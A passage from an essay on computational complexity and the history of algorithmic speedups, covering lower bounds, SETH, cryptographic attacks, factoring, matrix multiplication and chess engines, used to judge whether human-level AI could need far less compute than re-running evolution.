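Other theorems show that speedups do exist. By the linear speedup theorem, if a Turing machine solves a problem in f(n) steps, then for any number c another machine solves it in about f(n)/c + 2n steps. With c set to 1,000, a computation that took 10^12 steps on an input of a million symbols takes about 10^9 steps. The new machine packs many symbols into one, so each of its steps does the work of many steps of the old one. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a thousandfold saving in FLOP.

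In 1967, Manuel Blum proved the speedup theorem, which states that some problems have no best algorithm. For every program that solves such a problem, another is enormously faster on all inputs beyond a certain length. The size of the speedup can be chosen in advance. For instance, there is a problem for which any program that takes t steps can be replaced by one that takes at most log2(t) on long enough inputs, so 2^(10^43) steps would become at most 10^43. The faster program can be improved in the same way, and so on without end.

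Blum built these problems by going through a numbered list of all programs and choosing the answers so that every program that runs too fast gives a wrong answer somewhere. To solve such a problem, a program has to work out which programs on the list have already gone wrong, and the earliest ones take the most compute to check. But each program needs to go wrong only once, so a solver can store a short table of what happened to, say, the first ten programs and skip checking them. A table of the first hundred makes it faster still, and because the table can always be extended, there is always a faster solver.

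The theorem doesn't provide a way to get the tables. The faster programs exist, but Blum later proved that no general procedure can turn a program into one that is significantly faster on all but finitely many inputs, so nobody can count on finding them. The endless improvement also depends on inputs getting longer and longer. A task of fixed size always has a minimum number of steps, because steps come in whole numbers.

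Boris Trakhtenbrot and Allan Borodin independently proved an even more literal version of the idea that a slow algorithm implies a fast one. According to their gap theorem, there are time limits t(n) such that every problem solvable within 2^t(n) steps is also solvable within t(n), apart from finitely many inputs. This is consistent with the time hierarchy theorem, which applies only to time limits that a program can compute within the time they allow. Those include n^3 and every other limit that people normally use, but the limits in the gap theorem are artificial functions constructed for the purpose.

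### An algorithm that is already nearly optimal

Leonid Levin's universal search, known since 1973, has the best possible growth rate for any task where it is easy to check a proposed answer, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs every possible program at once, giving shorter programs a larger share of the time, and checks their outputs until one is correct. A program ℓ bits long gets about 1/2^ℓ of the time, so if the best program for the task has ℓ bits and takes t steps, universal search finds the answer in roughly 2^ℓ × t steps, plus the time for checking.

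The factor 2^ℓ doesn't depend on the size of the input, so in terms of growth rates universal search is as good as any algorithm that anyone will ever discover. But the factor makes it useless in practice. For a program of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, the factor is about 10^301. With 10^43 operations, universal search couldn't run even one step of a program longer than about 18 characters.

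(This doesn't conflict with Blum's theorem, because his problems have no cheap way to check an answer.)

So for these tasks, nobody needs to discover an algorithm with a better growth rate, and any savings must come from a constant factor, which the theory ignores. A forecaster asking whether 10^33 operations could replace 10^43 is asking about such a factor.

### Why proofs rarely settle practical cases

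Sorting and generalised chess are unusual in having strong lower bounds. Shannon proved that most functions need enormous circuits, but his argument doesn't identify any of them. Researchers would like to prove this for an explicit function, which usually means one whose answers a program can compute, or at least verify, in a reasonable time. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023), a survey of the computer scientist's research, says the biggest challenge in the area is to prove that some explicit function needs circuits whose size grows faster than any fixed power of the input length n.

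The best proven lower bounds on circuit size for explicit functions are only small multiples of n, the number of inputs. In the 1970s the record was 2.5n gates. Norbert Blum raised it to 3n in 1984, and no one improved on that for more than thirty years. Li and Yang reached 3.1n in 2021, which *Sumset Structure in Local Computation* still gave as the record in September 2026. The record now appears to be about 4n, which Yianni and Allahyar (2026), in *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT*, attribute to a report by Mishra and Santhanam, revised in early November. These figures are for circuits that may use any two-input gate. If circuits may use only AND, OR and NOT, the record is about 5n, and Carmosino and colleagues point out that it dates from 2002.

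All of these records come from a method called gate elimination. The simplest example is the parity function, which tells whether the number of "yes" inputs is odd. In any circuit that computes the parity of n inputs with AND, OR and NOT gates, one input can be fixed to a constant so that at least three gates become redundant, not counting NOT gates. The remaining circuit computes the parity of the other n − 1 inputs, or its opposite. Repeating this until one input is left removes at least 3(n − 1) gates, so the original circuit had at least that many.

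The bounds are so small because each step removes only a few gates and there are only n inputs to fix. More complicated arguments remove a few more gates per step, but *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) reports that one formal version of the method cannot prove any bound above 5n. It also reports that nobody has identified a function in the class NP, whose "yes" answers are easy to verify, that needs even 10n gates.

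The consequences are clearest for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Most researchers suspect that the compute it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the input's length. Yianni and Allahyar proved that it takes at least about 2.43 gates per bit of input, when the input is very long and the problem is written down in one particular way, improving on the elementary bound of one gate per bit. Current proofs therefore can't rule out a practical circuit for 3-SAT, such as one with 100 gates per bit.

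Researchers can prove much stronger bounds by assuming unproved conjectures, but these could be false. According to an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each said in 2026 that one of their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, on which hundreds of studies rely. The researchers who proposed the hypothesis are helping to organise an independent review.

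Unconditional proofs are hard to find. "There's no road map," the complexity theorist Michael Sipser told Quanta Magazine in *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023). Part of the explanation is the natural proofs barrier, a result by Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich. A common strategy is to find a property that most functions have but that functions computed by small circuits lack. But modern cryptography depends on functions that are easy to compute and look random. If these functions exist, such a property, if easy to recognise, could be used to distinguish them from truly random ones and break the encryption. The belief that this encryption is secure is therefore a reason to expect many attempted proofs of hardness to fail. Carmosino and colleagues note that gate elimination isn't known to face this barrier, but that doesn't make it a strong method.

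*OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), an article on the Czech news site Root.cz, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture about computations that use only arithmetic operations. If the proofs are correct, certain easily defined polynomials cannot be computed efficiently with only those operations. OpenAI also claimed exact growth rates for matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform, with a faster algorithm and a matching lower bound for each. Anthropic's proof has passed three independent computer checks, but Root.cz found no public record of a full review by human mathematicians. Even if all the results hold up, the new bounds concern growth rates in particular models of arithmetic, not the compute needed at a given size.

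So far, the lack of a proven lower bound has been very weak evidence that a much faster algorithm exists. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a task has a much faster algorithm, and that if it had none, researchers would have had a 1% chance of proving so by now. Learning that no such proof exists raises the 50% to 50.3%. If AI systems made these proofs so much easier that the 1% became 60%, the lack of a proof would raise the 50% to 71%. But that would help only with tasks that somebody can define exactly. Nobody has a mathematical definition of human-level AI, so nobody can yet prove a lower bound for it, and the lack of one should hardly change a forecaster's estimate.

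## Which problems are believed to have no much cheaper algorithm?

When researchers can't prove a lower bound outright, they often prove a conditional lower bound, which follows from an unproved conjecture. They show that a much faster algorithm for one problem would lead to a much faster algorithm for another, and that people have tried for decades to find the second algorithm without success. Anyone who believes the second problem is hard then has a reason to believe the first is too.

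### Edit distance

The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. The distance between "kitten" and "sitting" is three. The standard algorithm fills in a table whose entry in row i and column j is the distance between the first i characters of one string and the first j characters of the other. Each entry follows from three neighbouring entries, so two strings of n characters take about n² steps, or 10^12 for a million characters each. *Edit Distance Cannot Be Computed in Strongly Subquadratic Time* (Backurs and Indyk, 2014) cites an estimate that aligning the human and mouse genomes this way would take about 95 years.

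They proved that an algorithm taking n^(2−e) steps, for any fixed e above 0, would refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). SETH is a conjecture about k-SAT, the version of 3-SAT in which each condition involves up to k variables. Trying every assignment of "true" and "false" to N variables takes about 2^N steps. According to SETH, no algorithm does much better once the conditions are long enough: for every ε above 0, there is some k for which k-SAT takes at least 2^((1−ε)N) steps. If true, SETH rules out even an algorithm that takes 1.999^N steps for every k, which would save only about 5% of the steps at 100 variables.

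The proof converts a satisfiability problem into a pair of strings.

1. Split the N variables into two halves. Each half has 2^(N/2) possible assignments.
2. Turn each half-assignment into a list with one entry per condition. The entry is 0 if the half-assignment already satisfies the condition and 1 if it doesn't. Two half-assignments together satisfy every condition exactly when their lists never have a 1 in the same place.
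3. Write the lists as strings. For the first half of the variables, 0 becomes 0111 and 1 becomes 0001. For the second half, 0 becomes 0011 and 1 becomes 1111. Turning 0001 into 1111 takes three edits and every other pairing takes one, so the distance is larger wherever both lists have a 1.
4. Join the strings for each half into one long string, with padding that makes the pieces line up. The padding also caps the distance between two pieces, so a pair with many clashes adds no more than a pair with one. The total distance is then a known number if no two lists fit together, and at least 2 lower if some pair does.

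Computing the edit distance therefore solves the satisfiability problem. The long strings have roughly 2^(N/2) characters, times a factor that depends on the number of conditions. An algorithm that computes the edit distance in n^1.9 steps would solve satisfiability in about 2^(0.95N) steps, which is impossible if the conjecture is true.

This restricts growth rates much more than it restricts the compute needed for strings of a million characters. The fastest exact algorithm that Backurs and Indyk cite, from 1980, takes about n²/(log n)² steps. At this length, that could be up to 400 times fewer than n², ignoring constant factors, and it doesn't conflict with SETH. The theorem excludes an algorithm that takes n^1.5 steps but allows one that takes n²/1,000, even though both take 10^9 steps for a million characters. The strings in the proof also contain so much padding that a single list takes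 up more than two million characters, so strings of a million characters are too short to encode any formula this way.

It also applies only to exact answers on the hardest inputs. *Approximations schemes for Edit Distance and LCS in quasi-strongly subquadratic time* (Mao and Rubinstein, 2026) lists an algorithm that gets within a factor of about 3 of the true distance in roughly n^1.6 steps. For strings of a million characters, that is about 4 × 10^9 steps, 250 times fewer than filling in the table. If the strings differ by only 1,000 edits, exact algorithms need about 10^9 steps.

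### The conjecture may be false

The algorithms with which OpenAI and Anthropic claimed in October 2026 to have disproved the exponential time hypothesis would also refute SETH, which is a stronger conjecture. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, they solve k-SAT, for any fixed k, in a number of steps whose exponent is proportional to

N × log log N / √(log N).

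This grows more slowly than N, so it eventually falls below any fixed fraction of N. Brunner and colleagues treat the refutation as established. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the proof checker Lean has verified a slightly weaker bound, which would still be enough for the refutation.

Even if the refutation holds, a forecaster can still believe that edit distance takes about n² steps. Backurs and Indyk's proof needs only a weaker conjecture, about formulas whose conditions can be of any length, and Brunner and colleagues note that this conjecture remains open. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) derives the same lower bound from another hypothesis. However, one of the main reasons for believing the bound was replaced within weeks.

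The new algorithms would save nothing in practice. In *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, Dias and Lima (2026) assumed OpenAI's proof is correct and calculated how large a formula must be before the guarantee beats trying every assignment. OpenAI's paper doesn't give the constant in the exponent. If it were 3, the general bound would help only beyond about 10^126 variables. For formulas with a limited number of conditions per variable, they traced the constants through the proof and found no guaranteed saving until the total number of variables and conditions has more than a billion binary digits, which makes the formula far too large for anyone to write down.

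A long-standing conjecture about the 3SUM problem failed that same month. The problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and researchers had expected this to take about n² steps. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) reports that Alman and Vassilevska Williams solved it in n^1.9992. For a million numbers, that would save about 1% of the steps, even if the constant factor did not increase.

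So a belief that no faster algorithm exists can be wrong even after decades of work. The complexity theorist Ryan Williams, who is helping to organise the independent review of OpenAI's proof, says he was already on record as doubting SETH, partly because similar problems had faster algorithms (interview quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare*). But neither failure shows that large savings are available at realistic sizes, so they give little reason to expect that 10^33 operations could replace 10^43.

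### What P versus NP adds

P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. "Easy" means that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length. Most researchers expect the answer to be no, which is written P ≠ NP. Williams calls SETH "a severe strengthening" of P ≠ NP, which could easily be true even if SETH is false. The new algorithms don't settle P versus NP, because their step counts still grow faster than any fixed power of the input's length.

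P ≠ NP has no bearing on whether edit distance needs n² steps or n^1.5, since both are polynomial. For 3-SAT, it would rule out an algorithm that takes n^100 steps, but not one that takes n × 2^(n^0.1), which grows faster than any fixed power of n. Yet with a million variables, the second algorithm would take only about 16 million steps. P = NP might also be true only because of an impractical algorithm, such as one that takes n^100 steps.

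Brunner and colleagues propose relying instead on a 1990 conjecture by Stearns and Hunt, which is stronger than P ≠ NP but weaker than the refuted hypotheses. It implies that 3-SAT can't be solved in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1. Brunner and colleagues show that many existing conditional lower bounds still hold under it, with slightly smaller exponents.

### Ciphers and hash functions

Cryptography depends on certain problems continuing to require a lot of compute for everybody, at the sizes people use. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is probably the most widely used cipher. Its 128-bit version, AES-128, has 2^128 possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker who knows one message and its encrypted form can find the key by trying every possible key.

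In *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES*, Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger (2011) published the first attack on the full cipher that takes less compute than this. It takes as much compute as 2^126.1 encryptions, a reduction by a factor of 3.7. The lowest figure in de Carvalho and Kowada's *Revisiting the Biclique Attack on the AES* is 2^125.64, a reduction by a factor of 5.1. These attacks still test every key, but they group the keys and reuse part of the calculation within each group. In the 2^125.64 attack, the main step recomputes only 37 of the cipher's 200 table lookups for each key.

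That attack also needs the encrypted form of every possible 128-bit block under the secret key. Anyone who had all of those could already decrypt messages by looking them up. With only one known block, de Carvalho and Kowada's best attack has a time complexity of 2^126.69, about 2.5 times lower than trying every key. On one Intel processor with built-in AES instructions, an attack of this type ran only 17% faster than trying every key.

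Attacks that save much more computation succeed only against weakened versions of the cipher. AES-128 scrambles each block in ten rounds, and after more than 25 years of analysis, the best key-recovery attacks of this sort reach seven, according to a presentation by Sun, List and Zhang (2026). *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) describes how Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini used an AI model to improve a seven-round attack. The improved attack was still impractical and didn't affect the full cipher.

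Bitcoin offers a similar test with a direct financial reward. The hash function SHA-256 turns any data into 256 bits that look random. Miners repeatedly hash an 80-byte block header, changing a few bytes each time, until the result falls below a target. A miner who can make each attempt with fewer operations earns more from the same electricity.

A naive Bitcoin miner runs the core of SHA-256 three times per attempt. One of those runs uses only bytes that stay the same between attempts, so miners do it once and reuse the result. AsicBoost, which Timo Hanke published in 2016, shares some of the remaining work between attempts and speeds up mining by about another 20%. Together, these two improvements make mining a little less than twice as fast. Mining has become faster by many orders of magnitude since 2009, almost entirely because of more and better hardware.

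These examples show that some tasks resist shortcuts even when many skilled people have strong reasons to look for one. But the examples are a selected group, because people stop relying on ciphers and hash functions that turn out to be weak. Designing a function to resist shortcuts makes a large reduction in compute less likely but doesn't rule it out. Finding two inputs with the same output under SHA-1, an older hash function, should have taken about 2^80 evaluations. In 2017 researchers did it with roughly 2^63, about 100,000 times fewer.

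### Factoring

RSA, another widely used form of encryption, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a large number. Mathematicians studied this problem before cryptographers did, and for centuries they had no general method fundamentally faster than testing possible divisors. The table compares methods for a 2,048-bit number N, a common size for RSA keys. The figures for the two sieves are rough because they come from the standard growth formulas without the lower-order terms.

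| Method | Approximate number of steps | Steps for a 2,048-bit number |
|---|---|---|
| Trial division | √N | 10^308 |
| Quadratic sieve (1981) | exp(√(ln N × ln ln N)) | 10^44 |
| Number field sieve (around 1990) | exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)) | 10^35 |

The quadratic sieve saves 264 orders of magnitude by replacing the search for a divisor of N with a search for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N. Take N = 1,649. Dividing 41² by N leaves a remainder of 32, and dividing 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². Since 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, 114² and 80² leave the same remainder. The difference between these squares, (114 − 80) × (114 + 80) = 34 × 194, is therefore a multiple of 1,649. The largest number that divides both 34 and 1,649 is 17, and 1,649 = 17 × 97. For large N, the sieve collects many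 remainders that have only small prime factors and works out which of them multiply to a square.

On a quantum computer, Shor's algorithm, from 1994, would reduce the number of steps again. It would factor a 2,048-bit number in very roughly 10^10 operations, 25 orders of magnitude fewer than the number field sieve. But quantum operations are much slower and more expensive than ordinary ones, and nobody has reported running the algorithm near this size. A forecaster who counts only ordinary operations should leave Shor's algorithm out. For AES-128, the best-known general quantum method, Grover's search, would still need around 2^64 sequential evaluations of the cipher.

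For someone who knew only trial division, the log-uniform rule with a lower limit of a thousand steps would have given even odds that factoring could be done in about 10^155 steps or fewer. The quadratic sieve needs far fewer. With a lower limit of one encryption, the same rule would have given even odds that AES-128 could be broken in about 10^19 encryptions or fewer, but the best known attack needs about 7 × 10^37. The rule was much too pessimistic about factoring and, as far as anyone knows, much too optimistic about AES. This leaves open which case is more relevant to AI.

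### Which of these do AI tasks resemble?

A good cipher gives no sign that a guessed key is close to correct. If someone guesses 127 of the 128 bits of an AES key correctly, the output looks as meaningless as if every bit were wrong, so a search has nothing to guide it. Because users choose keys at random, almost every key has to be hard to find. This requirement, called typical-case hardness, is much stronger than worst-case hardness, which requires only some inputs to be hard.

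AI tasks are more like factoring than like AES. Nobody designed perception, planning or research to resist shortcuts, and photographs and sentences follow regularities that an algorithm can exploit. Developers can also measure partial progress, since a program that recognises half the objects in a photograph is better than one that recognises none. However, it took centuries for anyone to find the structure in factoring that makes the quadratic sieve work.

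Some research questions may be almost like codebreaking, with one right answer and no way to tell whether an attempt is close. Cryptographers can also construct learning problems that are as hard as breaking a cipher, though there is little reason to think that photographs or ordinary language contain them.

A forecaster could allow for this by giving, say, a 20% chance that some part of human-level AI resists shortcuts as well as a cipher does. In that case, no method would cut the 10^43 operations for re-running evolution by more than a factor of ten. If the forecaster uses the log-uniform rule for the other 80%, the chance that 10^33 operations are enough falls from 50% to 40%. Only strong evidence of such a part would make a large reduction unlikely, and no one has found such evidence in the abilities that people and animals already have.

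### Does complexity theory limit AI?

Ramez Naam pointed out that many important problems, such as simulating molecules, become much harder as they grow, and suggested that designing a more intelligent mind may be one such problem. Nathan Myhrvold argued that some mathematical problems will always be difficult for computers, and cited chess and Go as examples of very hard tasks.

The essayist Gwern Branwen answers both in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. He notes that computers had already surpassed people at both games. He argues that complexity results leave several ways around a hard problem:

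- An approximate answer may be good enough, as in the travelling salesman problem.
- The inputs that occur in practice may be far easier than the worst ones. He cites a planning program that solved a satisfiability problem with nearly 20 million variables and 70 million conditions in 14.5 seconds.
- Better code and specialised hardware can reduce constant factors.
- People can change the problem. A warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow lines or barcodes on the floor.

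He also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who points out that P ≠ NP would limit human brains as much as computers. To defeat humanity, machines would only need better imperfect methods than the ones people inherited from evolution, not exact solutions to the hardest problems.

Programmers discussing the essay objected that its point about constant factors is weaker than it sounds, because people have already worked hard to reduce those factors for important problems and there may not be much room left for improvement. They also thought that a problem's complexity is usually a decent guide to how much compute it takes in practice. Problems in the n log n class are generally easy, and those that seem to need exponential time are generally hard, though there are many exceptions.

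The objection fits the evidence from AES and Bitcoin, where years of work on constant factors saved a factor of five for AES and two for Bitcoin. It would also apply to the code that trains neural networks, which engineers have optimised heavily. A ten-billion-fold saving there, if one is possible, almost certainly requires a different algorithm. But the objection has little force against an estimate of the compute needed to re-run evolution, because nobody has tried to optimise that computation.

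Gwern's points about approximation and typical inputs are stronger, because accepting approximate answers or handling only typical inputs can reduce the compute needed by an almost unlimited number of orders of magnitude. Trying every assignment in his planning example would take more than 10^5,000,000 steps. But a forecaster can't use these points to reduce the 10^43 operations for re-running evolution. Evolution never solved hard problems exactly or prepared animals for the worst possible inputs, so that figure is already an estimate for producing minds that find approximate answers to typical problems. Gwern's points refute the claim that hard problems put human-level AI out of reach, but they leave open whether a method exists that needs ten billion times less compute than evolution.

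## How often have much cheaper algorithms been found for older computing problems?

Neither side in the 2021 debate had counted how often people found a way to use much less compute for a task they already knew how to do. The closest thing to such a count is *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021), which compares the first algorithm for each of 113 computing problems with the best one found since.

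### A survey of 113 problems

Sherry and Thompson started from 57 textbooks in 11 fields, including cryptography, robotics and bioinformatics, with one book per field for most decades since the 1960s. They listed a problem if a textbook treated it as important and at least one research paper dealt with it. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it always gave the exact answer and had a better growth rate on the worst inputs. This excluded algorithms that only halved the work at every input size. They also excluded quantum algorithms and those that spread the same work over more processors.

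The average problem had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. Just under half of the problems improved little or not at all, even on large inputs, but 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because a polynomial-time algorithm replaced an exponential-time one.

The table shows how many problems improved faster than computer chips did, and how fast the median problem improved. The last column compounds the median rate over forty years.

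| Input size | Problems that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year | Saving after 40 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% | 10 times |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 270 times |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 19,000 times |

One problem that shows how large the savings can get is finding the run of consecutive entries in a list that has the largest sum. In 1977 Ulf Grenander proposed trying every possible start and end and adding up the numbers between them, which takes about n³ steps. Algorithms that took n² and n log n steps followed within two years. Kadane's algorithm, from 1982, takes about n steps. It goes through the list once, keeping a running total and starting again from zero whenever the total becomes negative. For a million numbers, the steps fell from roughly 10^18 to 10^6, or twelve orders of magnitude in five years. No further improvement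 of that kind is possible, since any algorithm has to read the whole list.

### What the survey says about the log-uniform rule

Suppose the best known algorithm for a problem takes n³ steps, and reading the input takes n. The log-uniform rule then gives a 50% chance that n² steps are enough, for any n. Sherry and Thompson found that problems moved from the n³ class to the n² class at an average rate of 1.55% a year. At that rate, half of them would have moved after about 44 years. The share of problems that have an n² algorithm must be at least as high as the share for which people have found one, so 50% looks like a reasonable guess for cubic problems.

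The rule does worse on problems that never improved. With n³ steps and a million items, it gives only a 1 in 12 chance that the best possible algorithm saves less than a factor of ten. Yet nearly half of the problems in the survey hardly improved. Some had little room to improve, since 19% began with an algorithm that took n log n steps or fewer, and others may have a faster algorithm that nobody has found. This doesn't refute the rule, but a forecaster who wants to know what people will find should assign a higher probability to no saving than the rule does.

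The rule does worst on exponential problems, where it is far too pessimistic. Suppose a problem has 1,000 items and its first algorithm takes 2^1000 steps (about 10^301). With a lower limit of 1,000 steps, the rule gives a 2% chance that n³ steps (10^9) are enough. In the survey, 31% of problems began with an exponential or slower algorithm. If the 14% of problems that improved most all came from this group, then 45% of the group improved that much. Even half that share would be about ten times what the rule predicts. The rule's defender had conceded that it fails when the upper and lower limits are this far apart.

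### Matrix multiplication

Neural networks use most of their operations to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The standard method computes each entry in the product of two n by n matrices from a row of the first and a column of the second, using n multiplications and n − 1 additions. There are n² entries, so the method takes about 2n³ operations.

For 2 by 2 matrices, that means eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. If the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d) and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h), the seven products are:

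- p1 = (a + d)(e + h)
- p2 = (c + d)e
- p3 = a(f − h)
- p4 = d(g − e)
- p5 = (a + b)h
- p6 = (c − a)(e + f)
- p7 = (b − d)(g + h)

The top right entry of the result should be af + bh, which equals p3 + p5. The bottom left is p2 + p4, the top left is p1 + p4 − p5 + p7, and the bottom right is p1 − p2 + p3 + p6.

This replaces one multiplication with many extra additions, which isn't worthwhile for single numbers. But the formulas still work if each letter stands for a quarter of a large matrix, and multiplying two large blocks takes far more work than adding them. The seven block multiplications can be split into smaller blocks in the same way, and so on. The number of operations then grows as n^2.807, since 2.807 is the base-2 logarithm of 7. A well-known refinement takes about 6 × n^2.807 operations. That is about half as many as the standard method for matrices with 10,000 rows, and about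 a fifth as many for matrices with a million rows.

### Schemes found by machines

Strassen's trick, applied twice, multiplies 4 by 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. For ordinary numbers, nobody beat this until 2025, when Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a scheme with 48. An earlier machine search had found a scheme with 47, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to programs and automatic tests to select the best ones. Its scheme needed complex numbers, but within weeks *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed that requirement.

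Later work has improved these schemes without getting below 48 multiplications. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents a version with smaller rounding errors. Dumas, Pernet and colleagues (2026), in *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice*, cut the additions and other minor operations from 315 to 204. Agarwal (2026), in *Certified local rank and uniqueness barriers for a 48-term matrix-multiplication decomposition*, proved that any shorter scheme must differ from one of the known schemes in at least 13 of its 48 terms. A 47-term scheme might still exist, but small changes to that known scheme won't produce it.

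Applying the 48-multiplication scheme to blocks reduces the exponent from 2.807 to 2.792. The version with 204 other operations takes about 7.4 × n^2.792 operations, while Dumas and colleagues put the best comparable version of Strassen's method at about 5.7 × n^2.807. The new scheme needs fewer operations only for matrices with more than about 24 million rows. If both methods first convert the matrices into a more convenient form, the constants fall to about 5.7 and 5 respectively, and the threshold falls to about 4,500 rows, not counting the operations needed for the conversion. Either way, the gain at realistic sizes is a few percent at most.

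### Better exponents that nobody can use

Mathematicians have reduced the exponent much further than this. *Tensor Degenerations for Matrix Multiplication* (Sun, 2026) gives the history. Coppersmith and Winograd got the exponent below 2.376 in a 1990 paper, and decades of refinements then brought it down only to 2.371177. In 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it is at most 9/4, or 2.25. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler proof and a version that the proof checker Lean can verify.

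Two larger claims are less secure. OpenAI has reportedly claimed to know the exact growth rate, which would replace 9/4 as the best figure if the claim survives review. Sun also claims to have proved that the exponent is exactly 2, the lowest value possible, but this is unconfirmed, and Doğan and colleagues don't include it in their discussion of related work.

The long period without much progress below 2.37 was weak evidence that the limit was near. Doğan and colleagues show that their central inequality, applied to a construction Strassen published in 1987, already gives an exponent below 2.3212. The improvement depended on a way of adding up the contributions of overlapping blocks. Researchers had spent 36 years refining a different construction.

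Constant factors wipe out the thousandfold saving that the new exponent seems to offer with 10,000 rows, where n^2.25 is 10^9 and n³ is 10^12. Strassen's method gets its saving from a 2 by 2 scheme, while the methods with the lowest exponents need enormous schemes. OpenAI's bound of 9/4 is a limit that the exponent approaches as the schemes grow indefinitely. Sherry and Thompson knew of no implementation of Coppersmith and Winograd's algorithm or its successors, and the newer proofs give no reason to expect one soon.

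In 1968, someone applying the log-uniform rule, knowing only the standard method and that the result has n² entries, would have given even odds to an exponent of 2.5 or less. Researchers had found an algorithm with such an exponent by 1990. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the same rule gives even odds that a hundredfold saving exists, but after more than fifty years the usable saving is about a factor of two. A much better algorithm for that size may exist, but there is no sign of one in the work so far.

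### Gains that growth rates miss

An algorithm can also get much faster on the inputs people actually have while its worst-case growth rate stays the same. Katja Grace looked for such gains in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) and found that the gains from better algorithms were typically between half as large and about as large as the gains from better hardware.

One of her cases is mixed integer programming, which means finding the best plan under constraints when some quantities must be whole numbers, as in scheduling factory production. Versions of the program CPLEX released between 1991 and 2007 were tested on 1,852 real problems, apparently all on the same hardware. Speed roughly doubled every year, for a total speedup of tens of thousands of times. CPLEX was already a commercial product in 1991, so this was an improvement on a serious method. The speedup would not count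 as progress by Sherry and Thompson's measure, because the worst case still takes exponential time.

An even larger gain came in physics, where better algorithms sped up the simulation of certain models of magnets by seven orders of magnitude between 1970 and 1995, while faster hardware added three. Grace took this figure from a report arguing for more spending on scientific simulation, and she warns that such reports probably feature the cases with the most progress.

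Her data on satisfiability programs, which solve problems like 3-SAT, show how much that can matter. In competitions held between 2007 and 2011, problems that appeared in two consecutive contests took on average 35% less time in the second, or about 19% less per year. Times fell faster for harder problems, by 24% per year for those that had taken over 100 seconds and 9% for those that had taken under a second. João Marques-Silva, who works on these programs, had also collected problems to illustrate how fast the field was moving. One of them took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a factor of about 180,000, part of which may be due to faster computers. At the average competition rate, seven years would reduce the time by a factor of about four.

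### Chess in both directions

Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, make it possible to compare chess programs across decades. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) slowed down Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, and found that it matched Garry Kasparov's rating at the speed of a desktop processor from 1994. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997 when he was world champion, was a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips. Hippke estimated that better software had reduced the compute needed to play at Kasparov's level by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

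In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes for further experiments on that question. In the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue, he interpreted Hippke's results to mean that modern software would have won the 1995 world computer chess championship with about one-fiftieth of the compute the winner used. By his reading, though, old programs can hardly reach the playing strength of 2015, however much compute they get.

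A later experiment shows how both can be true. Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, tested Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s, against Stockfish 13. Stockfish matched Rebel while examining 800 times fewer positions per move (20,000 versus 16 million). When both examined about 17.5 million, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest, which puts it about 941 Elo points behind.

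Running Rebel on modern hardware gave it about 200 times the compute it had on a 1994 processor, but raised its rating by only 274 points, or about 36 points per doubling of compute. At that rate, it would need another 26 doublings, or about 70 million times more compute, to catch up. In practice it would need even more, because the gain from each doubling shrinks. For Houdini 3, a program from 2013, going from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added 303 points, but going from two million to four million added only 79.

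So Rebel and Stockfish differ in efficiency by a factor of 800 at Rebel's level of play and by at least tens of millions at Stockfish's. Mark Xu, another participant in the debate, explained this by saying that every algorithm has a range in which more compute makes it much better, with steeply diminishing returns beyond that. Newer algorithms are somewhat more efficient within the old range, but much of their advantage comes from a range that extends much further. On very slow machines the gap almost disappears, because no program can do much with so little compute.

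These factors are rough because they count positions rather than operations, and programs differ in how much work they do per position. Stockfish 13 also uses a small neural network, and the comparison leaves out the compute for training it. Christiano therefore preferred Stockfish 8, which has no such network.

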